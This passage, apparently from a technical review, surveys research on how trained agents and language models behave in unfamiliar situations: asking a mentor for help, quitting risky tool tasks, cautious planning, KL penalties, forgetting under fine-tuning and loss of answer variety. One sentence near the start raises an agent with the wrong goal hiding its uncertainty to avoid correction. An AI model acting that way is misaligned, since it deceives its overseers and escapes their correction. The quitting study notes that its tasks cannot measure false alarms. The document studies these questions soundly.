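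Plaut suggests that the elaborate detectors failed because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those they were designed for. Random timing succeeded because an agent that quickly gets the coin often finishes without help, while one stuck at the wall almost always gets help. With a 1 per cent chance of asking at each step, an agent has a 39 per cent chance of having asked after 50 steps and a 95 per cent chance after 300. This works only because running to the wall is harmless. If the wall were deadly, the agent would often die before it asked.

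Similar results appear outside CoinRun. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, including grid mazes, Procgen games and a simulated robot arm. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability was among the strongest. Methods based on output confidence clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten of the environments.

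Danesh and colleagues also proposed a method for choosing the threshold without access to the test environment. They train a weakened agent on only a few levels, use the ordinary agent as the expert, and pick the threshold that works best for this pair on the training levels. Choosing the threshold under the real test conditions instead made little difference in most environments. Replacing the threshold rule with a policy trained under those conditions helped substantially in ten environments. The main weakness was therefore the simplicity of the rules, not the choice of threshold.

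An agent with the wrong goal might also hide its uncertainty to avoid correction. Plaut accepts this and intends asking for help to be part of an agent's training, not a way to catch an agent that is already misbehaving.

### Language models that quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written instruction can make language models stop in risky situations. They gave 12 models, released in 2024 and 2025, 144 tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Another language model simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Without an instruction about quitting, an agent assumed the first address was correct and sent the money.

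A short instruction that mentioned the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. A detailed instruction required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action, or if it needed more information to act safely. This raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Results differed greatly between models. Each score cell below shows the result without any instruction about quitting, then the result with the detailed one.

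| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 / 2.22 | 1.05 / 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 / 1.87 | 1.16 / 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 / 2.11 | 1.96 / 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell so little partly because most of the models were not very helpful to begin with. A score of 1 means only a small chance that the agent did what the user wanted, and all the models except GPT-5 started near or below that level. Every task also had an ambiguity or missing information built in, and the simulator was designed to make the agent fail. The experiment had no routine tasks that the agent should simply have completed, so it does not measure false alarms. The same instruction might reduce helpfulness much more in ordinary use.

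The experiment also lacks a control condition. As Plaut, a co-author, points out, the improvement might come from telling the model to be careful rather than from letting it quit. A prompt that stresses safety without mentioning quitting would separate the two, and Plaut plans to add one. Judging by the published figures, quitting does not seem to explain the whole improvement. With the short instruction, the model Qwen 3 8B quit only 4 of the 144 tasks. Even if the score on each of those tasks had risen from 0 to 3, the average would have risen by only 0.08, but it rose by 0.33. The rest must come from the tasks that the model did not quit, through more careful behaviour or random variation.

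### Heaven or Hell

All these experiments had an expert to ask or an option to quit. Without either, an agent may have no safe way to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions. One leads to a state where it earns 1 at every step forever, and the other to a state where it earns 0 forever. The agent does not know which is which, and it can find out only by making a choice it cannot undo. An agent that always picks the first action earns 0 forever if that action is the wrong one, and an agent that tosses a coin earns half the maximum reward on average.

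Most theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone regularly resets it. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) take a practical approach, training agents to recognise and avoid irreversible states, such as one where a robot arm has pushed an object off the table, and to ask for help if they enter one. Asking for help works only if someone can undo the mistake, which is impossible once an agent is in Hell.

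### A guarantee with a mentor

Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the present state. In their theorem, regret means the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. They prove that an agent can keep both its regret and its number of questions growing more slowly than the number of steps, T. Over a long enough time, the agent therefore does almost as well as the mentor on average and rarely asks. (*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, a 2024 paper that Plaut also co-wrote, had covered only the avoidance of catastrophe.)

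The key assumption is local generalisation. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar state, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the mentor's own choice by at most L times the distance between the two states, for some constant L. The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's past answers.
2. The agent looks for the nearest state in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
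3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. The agent also asks at random in a small share of familiar states, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

When the agent acts wrongly without asking, the mentor has chosen the same action in a state at most ε away, so the mistake changes the probabilities by at most Lε. A mistake may still ruin every later step, but the algorithm makes few mistakes, and each has only a small chance of doing so.

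The weakness is the number of questions. Regret and questions both grow roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million steps this allows for questions in 3 per cent of steps if n is 1, 53 per cent if n is 10 and 93 per cent if n is 100. With ten dimensions, it would take 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the figure down to 1 per cent. The reason is that the agent needs the mentor's answers all over the space of states, and halving ε in ten dimensions multiplies the number of regions to cover by about a thousand. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

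The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, and the distances must reflect what matters for the task. In CoinRun, a level with the coin halfway along would have to count as very different from one with the coin at the end. The two are apparently close together when measured by the trained agent's internal features, so the agent would run past the coin without asking for help. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and knows a limited set of policies that includes the mentor's. The mentor can be imperfect, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor.

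### A guarantee without a mentor

Sarah Liaw and Plaut (2026) replace the mentor with a safe fallback, according to Plaut's summary. At each step, the agent either follows the policy it learned in training or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Following the policy earns a positive reward in a fully familiar state but may earn a very negative one in an unfamiliar state. The reward for following the policy can change only gradually as states become less familiar. For example, if it is 1 in a fully familiar state and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance from that state, it is at least 0 at a distance of 0.5 and at least −1 at a distance of 1.

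The algorithm divides the states into small regions. In regions close to the familiar state, the agent follows its policy until it has enough evidence that the reward there is negative. In distant regions it always abstains, even though the policy might have worked in some of them. The cutoff between close and distant moves outwards if the agent has more steps to learn. Liaw and Plaut prove that regret, now measured against the best possible policy, grows more slowly than the number of steps.

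This result does not solve Heaven or Hell. It assumes that each state is drawn independently of the ones before, so a mistake may be serious but cannot trap the agent in a bad state. But a surgical robot that cuts an artery changes every state that follows. Some situations have no safe fallback. For example, a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't do nothing. And some rewards do change suddenly, such as when one more step would take the agent off a cliff.

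### Adapting cautiously

An agent that can neither ask for help nor abstain can still choose its actions more carefully. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) first train an ensemble of models to predict the outcome of each action, using varied simulations where crashes do no harm. In a new environment, the agent plans with these models and updates them as it gains experience. As their predictions become more certain, the agent has less reason to be cautious.

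The method, CARL, has two versions. One scores each plan by the average of the worst half of its predicted outcomes. Suppose the models predict rewards of 10, 8, 2 and −4 for a fast turn and 3 in every case for a slow one. The fast turn has the higher average, 4, but its worst half averages −1, so the agent turns slowly. The other version subtracts a penalty for the predicted risk of catastrophe, so it needs simulations in which someone has marked the catastrophic states.

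In a driving task, the simulated cars were 0.05 to 0.10 units wide in training and up to 0.20 wide in testing. The version with the catastrophe penalty did slightly worse than other methods with familiar widths but better with the widest cars. At a width of 0.20, it was the only method that turned the corner without hitting the edge of the road, because it drove slowly and took a wide turn. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, it also did slightly worse with familiar pole lengths and better with much longer poles, although with the longest ones it only delayed the fall.

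This is better evidence of a trade-off than most comparisons between methods, because one of the other methods used the same kind of models and the same training, and differed only in planning without caution. The loss with familiar cars also makes sense, because the agent is not told how wide its car is and so starts out cautious even when the width is ordinary.

Planning for low rewards was less reliable than avoiding catastrophes. In a task where a robot hand rotates two balls, the agent that planned for the worst half of outcomes dropped them more often than the agent without caution. When a running robot had a disabled foot, planning for the worst half of outcomes earned a reward of about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for the agent without caution and about 1,400 for the agent with the catastrophe penalty. Zhang and colleagues let the agents restart after a crash, so even the agent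 with the catastrophe penalty could learn from failures that might destroy a real car.

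## Keeping a fine-tuned language model close to its starting point

A language model can already do many things before reinforcement learning begins, so a developer can try to protect its behaviour in unfamiliar situations by limiting how much training changes it. For such a model, "new situations" covers several different cases. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on chemistry questions:

- **Variants of the trained task** are chemistry questions of a kind that training left out, such as questions about a new family of compounds.
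- **Other tasks** are things the training might help with indirectly, such as physics questions.
- **Earlier abilities** are things the chatbot could do before and should still be able to do, such as writing poems.

The same training could improve the answers about new compounds, have no effect on the answers about physics and make the poems worse. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, or simply forgetting.

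### The penalty and its solution

The usual way to limit the change is to penalise the KL divergence of the new policy π from the starting policy π₀. For a single prompt, training maximises

J(π) = expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π(y) is the probability of a complete answer y, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy is the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

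π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, take the logarithm of the formula and rearrange it:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for the reward in J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

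Suppose a model has to solve a quadratic equation. It factorises correctly 30 per cent of the time, completes the square correctly 10 per cent of the time, and gets the answer wrong 60 per cent of the time. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0. The table shows the best policy for several values of β, with divergences calculated using natural logarithms.

| β | Chance of a correct answer | Divergence from the start |
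|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.86 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.92 |

β works as an exchange rate: at the best policy, a little more divergence would bring β times as much extra reward. Between β = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for instance, the reward rises by 0.16 and the divergence by 0.46, which is 0.34 of reward per unit of divergence. Whatever the value of β, the model still factorises three times as often as it completes the square, because both methods earn the same reward.

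The table shows a trade-off between reward and closeness to the starting model. This is also a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance only if moving away from the starting model makes the model worse outside the training distribution. Developers normally calculate the penalty on the training prompts, so a chatbot trained on chemistry questions could stay close to its old answers on chemistry and still lose its ability to write poems.

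### What a nearby policy cannot learn

The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability under that model will never appear. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

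Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by training models to produce a particular film quotation. A model that started out producing it about 3.5 per cent of the time made no progress for 40 training steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned. Models first trained to avoid the quotation also failed, while models first trained to produce it learned quickly.

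These models earned reward only for the complete quotation. Clay and colleagues report that models can learn behaviour that is almost absent at the start if the reward gives credit for partial success. A designer who wants a model to learn something new therefore needs either a reward that gives partial credit or examples for the model to imitate first.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks, including common sense and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

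They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As the score on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply for mathematics. In a separate test with 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the larger ones started with better general abilities but lost them in the same way under supervised fine-tuning.

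Part of the difference may come from the examples rather than the training method. Other language models wrote the worked solutions used for supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and science, so the fine-tuned model was trained to imitate their writing instead of learning from its own answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on the science questions with two more methods. One sampled the model's own answers and trained it to reproduce only the correct ones. The model forgot roughly as little as it did with GRPO. The other method used fixed examples of both right and wrong answers, and it behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The difference came from whether the model learned from its own answers, not from whether its training included wrong answers.

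### Which experiment gave 0.96

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence of the starting model from the new one, measured on the new task. They report that a quadratic curve fitted to the data accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

This figure comes from a toy experiment called ParityMNIST. A small network first learned from 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothes. The experimenters then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could solve the task perfectly in many ways. In the experiments with language models, R² was 0.71.

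In the toy experiment, other measures predicted forgetting less well. R² was 0.93 for the KL divergence in the opposite direction and between 0.34 and 0.58 for three measures of how much the network's weights had changed.

The toy task was also simple enough for the experimenters to calculate which labels would keep the network closest to its starting point while making it perfectly accurate. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore reduce forgetting without reinforcement learning by choosing examples that the starting model was already likely to produce.

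### The closest correct policy

The theory behind RL's Razor explains why a model that learns from its own answers should stay close to its starting point. It treats reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 as a cycle in which the model samples answers, the algorithm discards the wrong ones, and the model shifts towards the distribution of those that remain.

In the quadratic example, 100 samples contain about 30 correct answers by factorising and 10 by completing the square. Without the 60 wrong answers, the proportions are 75 and 25 per cent. The divergence of this policy from the start is

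0.75 × ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92

No policy that is always correct can be closer to the starting model. A model that always factorises has a divergence of ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20, and one that always completes the square has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. All three score perfectly on the task. Supervised fine-tuning on a textbook that always completes the square would produce the most distant of the three.

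The theorem states that policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, converge to the correct policy closest to the starting one if the set of available policies has a suitable shape. Neural networks generally do not meet this condition, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also concerns the divergence of the new policy from the starting policy, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence of the starting policy from the new one. The theorem therefore makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning forgets less, but does not prove it.

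### How well divergence predicts forgetting

Other evidence for the link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27 per cent of the variation. Some models diverged more than others but forgot less. The divergence estimates used only 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation.

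*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting, but it uses the divergence on the old task. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward on the old task can fall by at most

√(H × D / 2)

where H is the length of the answer in tokens and D is the average divergence per token of the old model from the new one. With answers of 500 tokens and a D of only 0.001, the limit is 0.5, so even a tiny average change per token could in principle halve a perfect score. No such limit holds for a divergence measured only on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues found a regularity in how networks behave, and they note that nobody yet knows the mechanism behind it or whether it holds for the largest models.

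### Biology: more imitation, worse transfer

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle new versions of the task they were trained on, rather than whether they forget earlier abilities. The researchers trained more than 100 models to predict the effects of genetic variants, choose drug targets or identify what proteins do. The out-of-distribution tests used unseen molecular networks, an unseen disease and unseen species.

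With more supervised fine-tuning, in-distribution accuracy kept rising after out-of-distribution accuracy had peaked. On the genetic task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's in-distribution accuracy rose from about 68 per cent after one pass through the examples to about 90 per cent after 16. Its out-of-distribution accuracy peaked at about 73 per cent after two to four passes and fell to about 68 per cent after 32. On the drug-target task, out-of-distribution accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points from its peak.

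Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning generally raised both in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. On the genetic task, it added about 5 percentage points out of distribution. On the drug-target task, a model from a different family gained 8 points in distribution and 15 points out of distribution between the first and sixteenth passes of reinforcement learning.

Fesser and colleagues then fixed the total at eight passes and varied how many used each method. One to three passes of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning, generally gave the best out-of-distribution results. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the genetic task, the best schedules reached about 78 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for supervised fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the mixed schedules. The schedules did not all use the same amount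 of computation, because a pass of reinforcement learning takes more than a pass of supervised fine-tuning.

### Robots: practice at recovering

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. The simulated robot had to put an object on a plate. One version learned by copying 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, and another learned with PPO after a brief warm-up on 140 demonstrations. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the tests in each group.

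| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Changed appearance (5 tests) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Changed objects, containers or instructions (7 tests) | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Changed positions, or an object that moves (3 tests) | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| All 15 changed tests | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The version trained with reinforcement learning did better in every group, but not always because it was more robust. When the appearance changed, both versions kept about 82 per cent of the success rate they had under training conditions. When positions changed, the reinforcement learning version kept 83 per cent and the other only 51 per cent.

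The likely reason is that the motion planner's demonstrations contained no failed grasps or moving objects. The robot that learned by trial and error had dropped and missed objects during training, so it had practised recovering. In the test where the object suddenly moved partway through, it succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the robot that had copied demonstrations.

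The supervised version may also have trained for too long. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,000 demonstrations and about an eighth as many training steps. Its supervised model scored 0.82 under training conditions and 0.62 in the changed tests, both higher than the original supervised model's scores. A poor choice of supervised baseline could therefore account for about a third of the original gap of 0.20 in the changed tests.

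### New combinations of familiar parts

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) tests whether language models can combine familiar parts in new ways. In one test, a model learns to translate short commands, such as "jump twice and turn left", into sequences of actions, and then has to produce longer sequences. An 8-billion-parameter model got 11.9 per cent of these right after supervised fine-tuning, and 23.4 per cent after a supervised warm-up followed by GRPO with a KL penalty. On a test of database queries, the average score over three kinds of new combination rose from 81.1 to 83.9 per cent.

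The supervised models' wrong answers contained more fragments that were common in the training data. Fu and Liu report scores only for unseen combinations, so their results show better generalisation but not whether in-distribution performance changed.

### One good answer or many

Reinforcement learning can raise the average score while making a model's answers less varied. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a KL penalty, if one answer has the highest reward, the best policy is to give that answer every time, even if the reward is perfectly accurate.

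In theory, the closest correct policy in the quadratic example would keep both methods in their original proportions, but ordinary policy-gradient steps don't quite do this. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable score (a logit) for each of the three possible answers. Each small step raises the score of a correct answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so the more common method becomes increasingly dominant. By the time the model is right 99 per cent of the time, it factorises about 95 per cent of the time and completes the square only 4 per cent of the time. Its divergence from the start is 1.02, compared with a minimum of 0.86 for that success rate, so the policy has stayed fairly close to the start while nearly losing one of its two methods.

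Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out when a reward reduces variety. Raising the logit of a token by a small amount ε changes the entropy H by about

−ε × p × (H + log p)

where p is the token's probability. Rewarding the token therefore increases entropy if p is below e^(−H) and reduces it if p is above that value. If we treat the three answers to the quadratic as tokens, the threshold at the start is 41 per cent. Rewarding either method increases variety at first, but once factorising passes the threshold, further rewards for it reduce variety. This analysis assumes that there is no KL penalty.

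Evaluators can detect a loss of variety by letting a model try each problem several times. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30 per cent of the time before training, and afterwards always solves one and never the other. Its pass@1 rises from 30 to 50 per cent, but its pass@8 falls from 94 to 50 per cent.

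In Fu and Liu's experiments, pass@1 on the longer commands rose from 11.0 to 23.9 per cent, while pass@10 barely changed, from 23.8 to 24.4 per cent. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to give right answers it could already find within ten attempts. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models can lose the ability to solve individual prompts during ordinary reinforcement learning and not regain it. Replaying earlier successful answers during training kept pass@64 and pass@128 higher.

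Whether this matters depends on how people use the model. A higher pass@1 helps someone who takes the first answer, but someone who generates 100 proofs and checks them by computer may do better with the more varied model.

### Does the penalty cost anything?

Shenfeld et al. and Liu et al. got good results without a KL penalty, but training without one is not always stable. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), a robot model trained with plain PPO collapsed on about half of the tasks. Adding a term that rewards imitation of successful behaviour gave an average success rate of 0.93, compared with 0.70 for supervised fine-tuning on the same ten initial demonstrations.

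Poyarkov and colleagues measured how a penalty that kept the robot close to the supervised model affected both scores. In the temporary version, the penalty stayed at full strength for 100,000 steps and then faded to zero over the next 200,000.

| Training | Steps | Training conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| PPO, starting from the supervised model | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.69 |
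| PPO with a temporary penalty | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| PPO with a permanent penalty | 1 million | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The temporary penalty matched the results of plain PPO in half the time. Making it permanent lowered the score under training conditions by 7 percentage points without improving the score under changed conditions. Some of these results come from a single training run, and a much weaker temporary penalty did worse than none at all (0.68 and 0.52), which is hard to explain, so the differences of a few points are uncertain.

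Starting from the supervised model raised the average over the changed tests, but it lowered the success rate from 0.67 to 0.51 when positions or movements changed. The robot had apparently overfitted to the demonstrated movements. Staying close to the starting point helps only if the starting point behaves well in the new situation.

### When the two scores part

In-distribution and out-of-distribution scores tend to rise together while a model is still learning a skill that both tests require. Learning to grasp an object helps on any table, and early supervised fine-tuning on biology also helped with unseen networks. If these models had learned less in training, they would have done worse in both settings.

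In-distribution and out-of-distribution scores diverge when further training mostly teaches the model details of its training examples, as in the later passes of the biology study. They can also diverge under reinforcement learning if the behaviour that earns the most reward in training fails elsewhere. This happened with the model built to mix 20 policies, whose accuracy on the other questions fell to zero. Over-optimising a flawed reward creates the same risk, which a KL penalty or stopping earlier can reduce.

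Training on a wide range of prompts can still damage a model if the reward is uninformative. Clay and colleagues report that random rewards on a broad set of prompts made models answer more randomly and degraded their abilities. On a narrow set of mathematics prompts, random rewards could improve performance if the model already tended to give the right answer.

A developer can also preserve earlier abilities by including examples of the old behaviour in the training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model that has one old behaviour and must learn a new one. If supervised fine-tuning uses only examples of the new behaviour, the best fit to the data drops the old one completely. If a share λ of the examples shows the old behaviour, the best fit keeps it with weight λ. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty barely disturbs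 the old behaviour when the two behaviours are very different, but the analysis assumes a training target that explicitly includes the old one, so it gives no such guarantee to a developer who never specifies which abilities to keep.
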